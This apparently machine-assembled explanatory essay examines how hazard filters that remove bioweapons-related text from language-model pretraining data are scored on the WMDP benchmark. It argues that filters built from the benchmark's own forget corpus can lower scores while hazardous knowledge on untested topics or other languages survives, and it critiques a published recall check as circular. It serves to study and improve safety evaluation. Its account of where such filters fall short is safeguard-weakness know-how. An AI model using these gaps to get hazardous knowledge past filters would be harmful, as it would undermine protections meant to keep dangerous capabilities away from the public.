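# Overfitting hazard data filters to the question sets used to score them

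## How hazard filters are built and scored

A hazard filter removes documents on hazardous subjects, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, from a language model's training text so that the model never learns the material. To test the filter, developers give the trained model a set of exam questions, called the outcome benchmark, and compare its score with that of a second model trained on the unfiltered text. The filter is considered successful if the model trained on filtered text scores lower.

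That reading of the score assumes that the questions represent hazardous knowledge in general. The assumption weakens when the filter and the questions come from the same source, because a filter that removes mainly what the questions cover will lower the score even if it leaves plenty of related knowledge in place. Statisticians call this overfitting, meaning that a method fits the cases at hand better than it fits the wider class that matters.

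Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. A developer collects text, mostly from the web, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Facts in the text end up in the weights as a by-product. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained fairly small models on 500 billion tokens from about 410 million web documents, then on another 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text in a final stage called annealing. Nobody can read that much text, so nobody knows in detail what a model could have learned from it.

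According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some kinds of text contribute far more than others to dangerous capabilities. For instance, a model trained on virology papers might be better able to help with harmful biology. After training, developers can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests or try to erase the knowledge, which is called unlearning. But *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing a capability from a base model as extremely hard, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) gave much the same reason for filtering the training data instead in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post that accompanied the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, the research group EleutherAI argued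 that a model entirely ignorant of a subject is unlikely to help with it, even if its refusals no longer work.

Most leading developers now run some basic data filter for safety, but their methods are largely unknown. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight broad strategies for keeping harmful text out of training data, including word lists, classifiers and blocklists of web addresses. The survey covered toxic and discriminatory content, but its complaint that recent reports seldom disclose the scripts or results also applies to filters for weapons content. In August 2025, EleutherAI wrote that no company that mentioned a safety filter had described its method, how much text it removed or its measured effect. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic partly filled that gap the same month.

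### From a definition to a trained model

Every filter starts from a definition of the hazard, because documents don't come labeled as dangerous. Chen and colleagues defined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hazards with written rules that they called a constitution. O'Brien and colleagues took an existing definition from the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. They targeted the knowledge those questions test, and built their filter from the collection of papers that WMDP's makers had released with the benchmark.

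Developers next collect seed documents, which are examples that someone has judged typical of the hazard, and use them to build two tools. The simpler one is a blocklist, a list of terms that mark a document for removal or a closer check. The other is a classifier, usually a small language model, which learns from labelled hazardous and harmless documents to score new ones.

The choice of filter depends a good deal on how much computation it needs. Chen and colleagues tried methods ranging from matching a list of names against each document to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, judge it. Running the large model over a whole pretraining collection would have taken too much computation, so they used a much smaller classifier. O'Brien and colleagues applied a blocklist first. It passed every document with fewer than two blocked terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection,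 and only the remainder needed the classifier. The most computationally demanding version of the whole pipeline added 0.83% to the computation that training required.

The filter deletes a whole document when its score exceeds a threshold. Undesired passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out, so the filter removes harmless text along with them.

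The developer then trains two models that differ only in their data. Filtering leaves less text to train on, which could itself weaken a model. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered collection from a larger pool, so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on a little of the remaining text a second time, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered model. Because the architecture and length of training are the same, any difference in test scores beyond the noise comes from the filter.

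### Precision, recall and the threshold

Suppose a collection of 10,000 documents contains 100 that are hazardous. With the threshold at 0.5, a classifier removes 80 documents, 60 of them hazardous. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is 60/80, or 75%. Its recall, the share of hazardous documents that it removes, is 60/100, or 60%, and 40 hazardous documents get through. The developer lowers the threshold to 0.1, and the classifier removes 300 documents, 90 of them hazardous. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. Only 10 hazardous documents get through, but the classifier also removes 210 harmless ones, up from 20.

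How aggressively a developer filters depends on how much harmless text they will give up to remove each additional hazardous document. O'Brien and colleagues leaned towards removing too much. Their blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. Adding the classifier, with removal if any part of a document scored above 0.0105, reduced this to 4.96%. A more ordinary-looking threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%.

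On labelled documents, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. Precision fell to 44% when the labelled set included ordinary web pages. The low precision was less of a problem because the classifier could restore documents that the blocklist had wrongly flagged.

The 98% recall in the worked example depends on knowing that there were exactly 100 hazardous documents to find. In a real collection of several hundred million documents, nobody knows the number. Developers can compute recall only on a labelled sample, which reflects its makers' idea of what counts as hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that their expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, although the same knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To widen the sample, they had a language model rewrite papers in forms like these. This added variety in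 style, but the rewritten papers still covered the same subjects as the originals.

### Scoring the trained model

Testing the model itself doesn't require knowing what was in the collection. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions to measure hazardous knowledge. To see what else the filter had damaged, they used chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, along with tests of prose, code and mathematics.

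Raw accuracy is awkward to interpret, because guessing among four options already yields 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore worked with chance-adjusted accuracy, the filtered model's margin over guessing as a share of the unfiltered model's margin:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) ÷ (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

At the selected threshold, filtering reduced the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, giving a relative score of 0.67, which means the filter removed about a third of the measured knowledge. Each accuracy figure has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the drop is real, but its size is approximate.

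A model that doesn't know the subject won't necessarily score 25%, either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They removed every question from their own multiple-choice test that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. Without a step like this, part of the score that remains after filtering may reflect test-taking skill rather than hazardous knowledge.

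### How WMDP was made

Both teams scored their filters on WMDP, so its design bears on both results. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to create a public measure of hazardous knowledge. The tests that governments and companies used at the time were private and covered only a few routes to harm. A public list of dangerous questions with the correct answers would itself be dangerous, so they asked about proxy knowledge, which is publishable knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind.

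The team began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and how a language model might help. The cybersecurity stages run from reconnaissance to what an intruder does after a break-in, and the chemistry stages run from obtaining materials to deployment. The biology threat model follows a cycle of planning, building and testing. The team then derived topics from the threat models, including six for biology, among them dual-use virology, viral vector research and the history of biological weapons. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-option questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

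The team also immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped assess the set against US export controls. The team used some of the biology questions that failed this review as a private test set.

The literature gives two sizes for the WMDP benchmark. The original release had 4,157 questions, according to the launch post, Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*. The revised paper gives 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The current data match the smaller figure, as Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* listing on Hugging Face shows about 3,670 questions. Because the first release had 489 more questions than the revised version, scores on the two are not strictly comparable.

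Li and colleagues proposed that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to combine what it knows. Filter developers rely on the first claim, which is reasonable for a model that nobody has altered with WMDP in mind. Such a model learned its biology from whatever its training data contained, so if it does badly on six topics, it will probably do badly on related ones. The inference is much less secure if somebody has removed material on those same six topics from the training data.

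### Overlap from the first release

Li and colleagues published the questions together with a forget corpus, which is material for lowering a model's score on those questions. They wanted to encourage research on unlearning, and an unlearning method needs examples of what to erase.

For biology, the forget corpus holds 24,453 papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including papers the experts used to write the questions. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the release does not show which question came from which paper, so nobody outside the project can tell how many questions came from the corpus. The harmless counterpart is a "retain" set of 66,360 general biology papers. To build it, Li and colleagues left out the forget papers and then used keywords to exclude papers on the benchmark's topics. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart therefore learns a boundary that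 the benchmark's makers chose.

Li and colleagues built the cybersecurity corpus differently, with a similar result. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for about twenty terms related to the benchmark's topics. They then had a language model grade each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content on those topics, and kept only those graded 9 or higher. The published corpus has about a thousand entries.

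CUT, the unlearning method in the first release, also depended on keywords. The keywords came from the same threat models as the questions, and for biology they were the benchmark's category names. CUT's successor, RMU, uses the forget corpus to disrupt the model's internal processing of similar text. RMU lowered the accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%.

Li and colleagues openly described the forget data as "an unlearning distribution which approximates WMDP". They said they withheld the questions from the method because they were interested in methods that generalise, removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge when given only limited samples of it. Withholding the questions rules out the crudest way of cheating, which is to suppress 1,273 particular answers and leave everything else intact.

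This design is sound for comparing unlearning methods. It resembles the usual machine learning practice of training on one part of a dataset and testing on another. However, it tests only a narrow kind of generalisation, from papers to questions that experts wrote from similar papers. Generalisation from the benchmark's topics to hazardous biology as a whole needs separate evidence. This distinction mattered more once developers of pretraining filters began using the same corpus. Li and colleagues had not designed it to specify what to remove from web data. They had mentioned filtering mainly as an alternative with drawbacks, chiefly that an attacker could restore the missing knowledge through further training.

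Overfitting a hazard filter to its test questions is easily confused with benchmark contamination, which is much better known and has the opposite effect on scores. In contamination, test questions or their answers get into the training data, and the model memorises them. Its score rises, and people overestimate what it can do. With an overfitted filter, knowledge of the test guides what the developer removes from the training data, so the score falls and people underestimate how much the model knows.

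The usual check for contamination, searching the training data for the test questions, does not detect a filter overfitted to those questions, because filtered data with no trace of them passes the check. Contamination and overfitting can also occur in the same experiment. Li and colleagues observed that many of the biology questions draw on open-access papers that are probably already in models' training data. Part of an unfiltered model's score may therefore come from having trained on those papers. A filter that removes them also removes that advantage, and the drop in score will look like a general loss of hazardous knowledge.

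## How a score can fall while hazardous knowledge survives

A benchmark score is an average over topics. Simple mathematics shows when that average understates the hazardous knowledge that survives a filter, and by how much. The calculation applies to one filter that a developer has already built. Choosing the best-scoring of several filters adds a further error.

### Hazard weights and benchmark weights

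Divide hazardous knowledge into topics, and call any one of them k. Each topic has three numbers:

- h_k, the hazard weight, is the topic's share of the total danger.
- b_k, the benchmark weight, is the topic's share of the benchmark's questions.
- s_k, the surviving share, is the fraction of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the topic that the filtered model still has.

The hazard weights sum to one, and so do the benchmark weights. If the unfiltered model knows every topic equally well, the relative score (accuracy adjusted for guessing) equals the sum of b_k s_k over all topics. The share of hazardous knowledge that really remains, or true residue, is the sum of h_k s_k. The error is the difference:

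error = Σ h_k s_k − Σ b_k s_k = Σ (h_k − b_k) s_k

A positive error means that more hazardous knowledge remains than the score suggests.

If the benchmark weights match the hazard weights, every term is zero and the score is right, whatever the filter did. The score is also right if the same share s survives in every topic. The error is then s times the sum of (h_k − b_k), which is zero because both sets of weights sum to one. Overlap between the filter and the benchmark therefore causes error only when it makes removal uneven across topics, even if the developer copied every keyword from the benchmark.

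Even when removal is uneven, the error is positive only if knowledge tends to survive in the topics that the benchmark underweights. If it tends to survive in the topics that the benchmark overweights, the error is negative and the score overstates the danger. If survival is unrelated to the difference in weights, the positive and negative terms tend to cancel.

The error also can't exceed D times the gap between the largest and smallest surviving shares, where D is half the sum of the absolute differences |h_k − b_k|. D is the amount of weight that would have to move between topics to turn the benchmark weights into the hazard weights. If D is 0.1, the score can't be off by more than 10 percentage points, however unevenly the filter removes knowledge across topics.

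In a real benchmark, each topic's weight depends on how many questions cover it. In the original release of WMDP, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions (23%) were about viral vector research. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions, 1,455 (65%) were about finding vulnerabilities and preparing attacks, and only 21 (1%) were about reconnaissance. These weights partly reflect danger, because Li and colleagues deliberately concentrated on the stage of a cyberattack that is often hardest. But they also left some areas of dual-use biology out of the public set because listing them would have been risky. Those areas have a benchmark weight of zero but presumably a hazard weight well above zero. The benchmark and hazard weights therefore almost certainly differ, and the size of the resulting error depends mainly on how unevenly the filter works across topics.

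### Why repeated facts survive partial filtering

A filter with 90% recall on a topic may leave more than 10% of the knowledge available to the model, because documents repeat one another. If 50 documents state the same fact, the filter leaves about five of them, and five may be enough for the model to learn it.

Suppose that n documents state a fact and that the model has a small chance p of learning it from each one it reads. After filtering, about n(1 − r) of those documents remain. The chance that the model learns the fact from none of them is (1 − p) raised to the power n(1 − r), which is close to exp(−pn(1 − r)). Writing a for the product pn, the chance that the model does learn the fact is 1 − exp(−a(1 − r)). Without a filter it would be 1 − exp(−a). The surviving share is the ratio of the two:

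s_k = (1 − exp(−a(1 − r_k))) ÷ (1 − exp(−a))

The number a measures how thoroughly a model learns a typical fact from the unfiltered text. It grows with the number of documents that repeat the fact and with the model's ability to learn from each one. When a is close to zero, knowledge falls in proportion to the number of documents, so a filter with 90% recall leaves about 10% of the knowledge. The same recall leaves 27% at a = 3 and 63% at a = 10.

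A missed document matters most when the filter misses few others. With a = 3, lowering recall from 100% to 99% brings back about 3% of the knowledge, while lowering it from 31% to 30% brings back only about 0.4%. Experiments show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When they let even a little Spanish through, the model's predictions of Spanish text improved quickly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tested the effect of deliberately adding errors to the filter's labels. A small rise from a low error rate made the filter much less effective, but at high error rates further errors made little difference.

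Researchers can rarely count how often real training text states a given fact. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 2,048 facts, such as what an imaginary company sells, and inserted differently worded statements of them into the pretraining text of a model with 360 million parameters. On four-choice questions in English, accuracy went from 34% for facts left out of the training text to 96% for the most repeated ones. It rose rapidly over roughly the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Setting a = 3 in the formula above also gives an unfiltered accuracy of 96%, so for a model of that size, a = 3 corresponds to a fact that appears about a thousand times.

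Larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining text up to 256 times. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised material after fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter model. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the question sets. The same number of copies produced weaker memorisation when the corpus was five times as large, and the 1-billion-parameter model did not retain material that appeared only in the first quarter of training. So the value of *a* depends on the model, the size of the corpus and when the material appears in training, as well as on the fact.

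This suggests that a filter that works on a small test model could leave more knowledge in a large one, even at the same recall. The evidence so far doesn't show this. In the medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering became more effective as models grew, up to the largest size tested, 1.8 billion parameters. The paper still raises the possibility that much more capable models could learn from the few samples the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much recall larger models require as an open question.

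### A worked example

Suppose there are five equally hazardous topics, so each has a hazard weight of 0.2. The benchmark covers three of them equally and omits the other two, so its weights are one third for each tested topic and zero for each untested one. Let a = 3 everywhere. A developer has built a filter from the same sources as the benchmark, and the filter's recall is 0.98 on the tested topics and 0.30 on the others.

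Without filtering, the model learns 1 − exp(−3), or 95%, of the facts in each topic. It answers questions on those facts correctly and picks at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.95, or about 96%. With filtering, it learns 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8%, of the facts in the tested topics, and its accuracy falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.058, or about 29%, close to the 25% expected from random answers. The relative score is 5.8 ÷ 95, so judging by the benchmark, about 6% of the hazardous knowledge is left.

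In the two untested topics, the model still knows 88% of the facts (1 − exp(−2.1)), which is 92% of what it knew before. Across all five topics, the true residue is therefore 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 92%, or about 41%. On a test covering all five topics equally, the model would score about 54%.

Now replace this filter with one whose recall is 0.90 on every topic:

| | Recall 0.98 on tested topics, 0.30 on others | Recall 0.90 on all topics |
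|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy before filtering | 96% | 96% |
| Benchmark accuracy after filtering | 29% | 44% |
| Knowledge left according to the benchmark | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Knowledge actually left | 40.6% | 27.3% |
| Error, in percentage points | 34.5 | 0 |

The even filter has by far the worse score, yet it leaves only about two thirds as much hazardous knowledge as the uneven one.

The uneven filter's high recall on the three tested topics is still useful. Its recall averages about 0.71 over all five topics, and it leaves 41% of the knowledge, while a filter with 0.71 recall on every topic would leave 61%. The last missed documents matter most, so removing nearly all the documents on three topics removes more knowledge than removing 71% of them on all five. However, the score covers only the three tested topics, so it is a mistake to read it as a score for all five.

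The error doesn't depend much on the choice of a = 3. For the uneven filter, it is about 27 points when a is close to zero and 33 points when a = 10. It falls to 22 points at a = 30, because the tested facts are then so common that many survive even at 98% recall. The benchmark score would then show 45% of the knowledge remaining, so the filter would not appear to have worked.

The shape of the learning curve matters more. Gaber and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve, which rises faster than the exponential one at first and flattens more gradually, fitted their data better than a straight line. If a fact appeared 1,000 times and followed such a curve exactly, removing 98% of the copies would still leave 44% of the knowledge. The benchmark would then indicate that 44% remained, when the true figure was 64%. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) fitted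 a power curve to how well models trained on Wikipedia recalled facts of different frequency. With the exponent for their best model, the corresponding figures are 54% and 71%. The error falls to 20 points on the logarithmic curve and 17 on the power curve, but the filter removes much less knowledge than the exponential formula predicts.

Learning can also have a threshold. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the training text, and about 80% when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a model stores a body of facts only if doing so improves its predictions more than using the same capacity for other text. If hazardous topics behaved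 this way, and the threshold lay between the 2% of documents that remain on the tested topics and the 70% that remain on the others, the model would lose the tested topics completely and keep the others almost intact. The benchmark would indicate that nothing was left, though about 40% of the hazardous knowledge would remain. If 70% of the documents were also too few to cross the threshold, the model would lose all five topics and the score would be right.

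### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that a model knows only the facts it reads, but models can also infer facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from other facts the model retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model can still reach the target facts through several steps of reasoning if it retains the supporting knowledge. Both papers concern removal after training, but a model could likewise infer a conclusion if a filter deleted the documents stating it and kept those stating its premises.

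*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained on filtered data still produced some unsafe pictures, and that the few unsafe images the filter had missed could not explain all of them. The paper attributes the rest mainly to the models' ability to combine elements of individually safe images. By analogy, even a hazard filter with perfect recall, for which the formula gives a surviving share of zero, might leave some hazardous capability.

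Inference always raises the true residue, but whether it shrinks or widens the error depends on the questions. Suppose the filtered model can work out a fifth of the missing facts in every topic. If the benchmark scores reflect this, the uneven filter's relative score rises from 6% to 25% and the true residue from 41% to 52%, so the error shrinks by a fifth. If the questions test only recall of single facts, and the inferences take several steps, the score stays at 6% and the error grows to 46 points.

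Transfer between topics usually reduces the error. Losing the basics of the tested topics may make neighbouring topics harder to learn, and knowledge of the neighbouring topics may make the tested ones easier to learn. Both effects bring the surviving shares closer together. If each share moves a fifth of the way towards the average of all five, the error again shrinks by a fifth, from 34.5 to 27.6 points. Experiments are needed to measure how much transfer occurs in practice.

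Transfer can be very weak between languages. Gaber and colleagues found that reading a fact in Arabic helped a small model answer in English less than 1% as much as reading it in English did. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was about 6%. If a filter catches English documents better than Arabic ones, an English benchmark will therefore be a poor measure of what the model can still tell someone who asks in Arabic. The same formula applies, with each language treated as a separate topic.

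The hazard weights are disputed, and changing them can make the error larger or smaller. When the benchmark ignores some topics and the filter treats all the others alike, the error equals the ignored topics' share of the hazard multiplied by the difference in survival between them and the other topics. In the worked example that is 0.4 × 86, or about 34 points. If the ignored topics carried a tenth of the hazard, the error would be about 9 points, and if they carried 70% it would be about 60.

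Experts may well disagree by that much. *BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts biology into three groups, from a very narrow set of high-risk topics to a broad range of harmless and useful knowledge. It places the potential for catastrophe in a "tiny fraction" of the information. If that is right, equal weights describe the hazard poorly, and the true residue depends almost entirely on what the filter did to a few narrow topics. In the worked example, the residue would be 6% if all those topics were tested and 92% if none were.

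## Keywords and seed documents taken from the benchmark's sources

A filter works unevenly across topics when its keywords and seed documents describe some topics better than others. This happens most easily when developers take both from the papers used to write the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* and described their method in enough detail to trace the benchmark's influence from the keywords to the final score.

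Their main source was WMDP's forget corpus, which includes papers that experts used to write the biology questions. The 2026 version of *Deep Ignorance* goes further and describes the corpus as the source of the questions.

### From papers to a blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues set aside 15,231 forget papers for training the filter and 2,444 each for tuning and testing it. They gave each training paper to Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, and asked it to list the specialised scientific terms. They told it to leave out ordinary English words and words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". They then showed Llama each term on its own and kept the ones it classified as relevant to biological risk.

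A further rule dropped terms that are common throughout biology. For each term, they compared the forget papers with WMDP's collection of general biology papers:

exclusivity = forget papers containing the term ÷ all papers in both groups containing the term

A term stayed on the list if its exclusivity was at least 40%. Forget papers made up about a fifth of the expert-labelled training documents, so a term equally common in forget papers and the other documents would score about 20%. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms.

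This rule ties the blocklist to the benchmark more closely than the choice of papers does. Li and colleagues had used keywords to keep the benchmark's topics out of the general biology papers, so exclusivity measures how strongly a term is associated with those topics rather than with danger. If the benchmark doesn't cover a hazardous topic, any papers about it are probably in the general group, where they count as harmless. If 30 forget papers and 70 general papers contain a term from that topic, the term scores 30% and the rule drops it, even though Llama found it in a forget paper and judged it relevant to biological risk.

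O'Brien and colleagues also used WMDP's material to choose the 40% cutoff. They tried a range of values and kept the one that worked best on their tuning documents, so the cutoff is suited to telling WMDP's two collections apart.

The main text of *Deep Ignorance* differs from the appendix on where the terms came from, stating that Llama read all 24,453 forget papers. If so, the papers used to test the blocklist also supplied some of its terms. The appendix is probably correct, because it is more specific and its figure of 15,231 papers matches the size of the training set. But those papers still make up 62% of the forget corpus, so well over half of the papers behind the questions also supplied keywords, unless the question writers happened to favour the other papers.

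The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, whatever its length. A long article has many chances to contain two, while a short forum post may pass because it states a hazardous fact using only one of them or in everyday language.

The stronger version of the filter deletes every flagged document. In pretraining this removed 8.42% of the collection, or about 34.5 million documents.

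### What the classifier learned from

In annealing, the weaker version adds a classifier, ModernBERT-Large, to restore flagged documents that look harmless. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents:

| Training documents | Labelled hazardous | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents released with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions of such documents | 45,801 | 18,575 |
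| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

Forget papers and rewritten forget papers make up 90% of the hazardous examples. The other 10% are web pages, and O'Brien and colleagues labelled only pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Every hazardous example was therefore either based on a forget paper or contained at least two terms taken from forget papers.

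The harmless examples include WMDP's texts on offensive cybersecurity, along with material on law, economics and physics. That makes sense for a biology filter, but "harmless" here only means outside the benchmark's biology topics.

The classifier also can't catch hazardous documents that the blocklist misses, because any document with fewer than two listed terms skips the classifier and goes straight into the training data.

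### The circular check on recall

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of labelled documents. The smaller set consisted of WMDP documents they had held back, along with rewritten versions of them. The blocklist caught 98.02% of the 9,782 hazardous documents in this set. The larger set added 7,664 web pages, of which Llama had labelled 1,027 as hazardous, and recall rose slightly to 98.21%. O'Brien and colleagues took these results to suggest that "the vast majority of proxy documents are likely being filtered".

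The web pages can't support that conclusion. They too came from the pages that the blocklist had flagged, so the blocklist was certain to catch all of them. The published figures confirm this. A recall of 98.02% on 9,782 documents means that the blocklist caught 9,588. Adding all 1,027 hazardous web pages gives:

(9,588 + 1,027) ÷ (9,782 + 1,027) = 10,615 ÷ 10,809 = 98.21%

This is the reported figure. If the blocklist had missed even one of the hazardous web pages, recall would have rounded to 98.20%.

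Allowing for rounding, the blocklist flagged every web page in the test, including the harmless ones. On the smaller set, precision was 58.28%, so the 9,588 correct flags came with about 6,864 false ones. On the larger set, precision was 44.02%, so the 10,615 correct flags came with about 13,499 false ones. The larger set therefore had about 6,635 more false flags, and it contained 6,637 more harmless pages.

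A sample of flagged pages is suitable for estimating the blocklist's precision. By Llama's labels, only 13% of the web pages in the test set were hazardous, so most of the blocklist's flags on web text are false alarms. The sample is also suitable for training the classifier, which is only run on flagged pages. But it can't be used to estimate how many hazardous pages the blocklist missed, because it excludes them.

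The 98.02% on WMDP documents is a real measurement, since the keywords came from other papers, but a narrow one. The 9,782 documents come from only 2,444 papers, each included with three rewritten versions. For two of the three rewriting styles, article and lecture, the prompts required the language model to keep all the technical terminology, which is what the blocklist searches for. The result shows that keywords from some forget papers can identify other forget papers, even after a model has rewritten them.

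A rough calculation shows how much depends on the pages that nobody sampled. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web pages in total and judged 11% of them hazardous, in the sense of containing proxy knowledge. If the same share applies to all 34.5 million flagged documents in the pretraining collection, about 3.9 million of them are hazardous. The blocklist passed the other 375 million documents. Its recall on the whole collection depends on how many of those are hazardous:

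| Hazardous share of the documents that passed | Recall on the whole collection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% |

One reason to expect a low share is that a page with detailed technical knowledge of a pathogen will usually contain at least two of 6,178 technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues also argued that the filters must have had high enough recall, because the filtered models' WMDP scores were close to chance. They acknowledged that they had not measured the filters' accuracy on the training data, because labelling so much text would be very difficult.

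Their argument is reasonable for the topics that WMDP covers. If half of the documents on those topics had passed the filter, the model would probably have learned a good deal from them and scored higher. But the argument fails for topics that WMDP doesn't cover, because the blocklist could have missed most of the documents on such a topic without affecting the score.

### What the filtered models lost

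O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and designed the unfiltered one with WMDP in mind as well. They trained it until it scored above 50% on the biology questions, and added extra scientific text to the annealing data partly to raise that score. This was a practical choice, because filtering can't make much measurable difference if the unfiltered model knows little.

The evaluation relied on two versions of the biology questions. The multiple-choice test, labeled "robust," has 868 questions and excludes guessable ones. The cloze test has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the answer options together. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing scores about 25% on either test.

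| | No filter | Blocklist throughout | Blocklist, with classifier in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |

The drops on both WMDP tests are much too large to be noise. The robust test has 868 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between the two filters on that test could easily be noise.

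The two tests give different estimates of how much knowledge was left. After adjusting for guessing, the blocklist removed all the knowledge that the cloze test could detect. On the robust multiple-choice test, the model kept 10.4 of its original 18.0 points above chance, or 58%. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in their blog post that their best filters lowered WMDP scores to near-random chance, which describes the cloze result much better than the multiple-choice one.

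Part of the disagreement may arise because models can still guess some answers on the robust test. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three of their screening models answered it correctly from the options alone. Their published scores imply that those models still got between 27% and 34% of the 868 remaining questions right that way. If the true floor is 30% instead of 25%, the filtered model kept about 41% of its margin above the floor. The cloze test has the opposite weakness, because a model that has read little virology may assign low probability to all four technical answers and so fail to pick out one that it would have chosen from a list.

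#### Questions that models can answer without reading them

The 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues left out of the robust test are informative too. O'Brien and colleagues called them shortcut questions and reported their scores separately, with slightly different figures for the robust questions than in their main results:

| | No filter | Blocklist throughout | Blocklist, with classifier in annealing |
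|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Robust questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The blocklist lowered accuracy by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by less than 9 on the robust ones. The large drop suggests that many of the shortcuts depend on familiarity with the subject, since removing biology papers should have little effect on test-taking tricks such as choosing the longest option. A model trained on a lot of virology text can often pick the option that sounds most like a virologist's writing, even if it hasn't learned the answer. A blocklist made of the field's vocabulary removes the text that makes this possible. Some of the fall in the full WMDP score is therefore probably a loss of familiarity with the field's wording rather than of the facts being tested.

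A failed experiment supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the forget papers with false information, hoping that training on the rewritten papers would make a model even less knowledgeable. The filtered models often scored higher on WMDP after this training, even though false biology shouldn't teach a model the right answers. The researchers suspected that text resembling biology was enough to help the models guess.

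The difference between the two kinds of question shrinks after adjusting for guessing. The blocklist left 50% of the score above the 25% guessing rate on the shortcut questions and 53% on the robust ones. With the classifier added, 66% and 49% remained. By this measure, the shortcut scores fell further mainly because they started higher.

However, 25% is probably too low a floor for questions selected because models can guess them. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the whole benchmark, and if that were the floor, the blocklist would have left only 11% of the margin on the shortcut questions. Since nobody knows the right floor, these questions can't be used to measure how much knowledge the filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues were right to leave them out of their main test.

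They also ruled out the possibility that the low scores reflected a general weakness at multiple-choice tests, which the filter could have caused by deleting too many exam-style documents. They trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents already screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap of nearly ten points remained.

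### Other tests built on the forget corpus

Much of the material for other tests of the filtered models also came from the forget corpus. Whether this is a problem depends on what each test measures.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a filtered model could use hazardous information that a user put in the prompt. They had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a forget paper. Models answered the questions with the abstract in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book). The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one on the open-book version but scored close to chance on the closed-book version.

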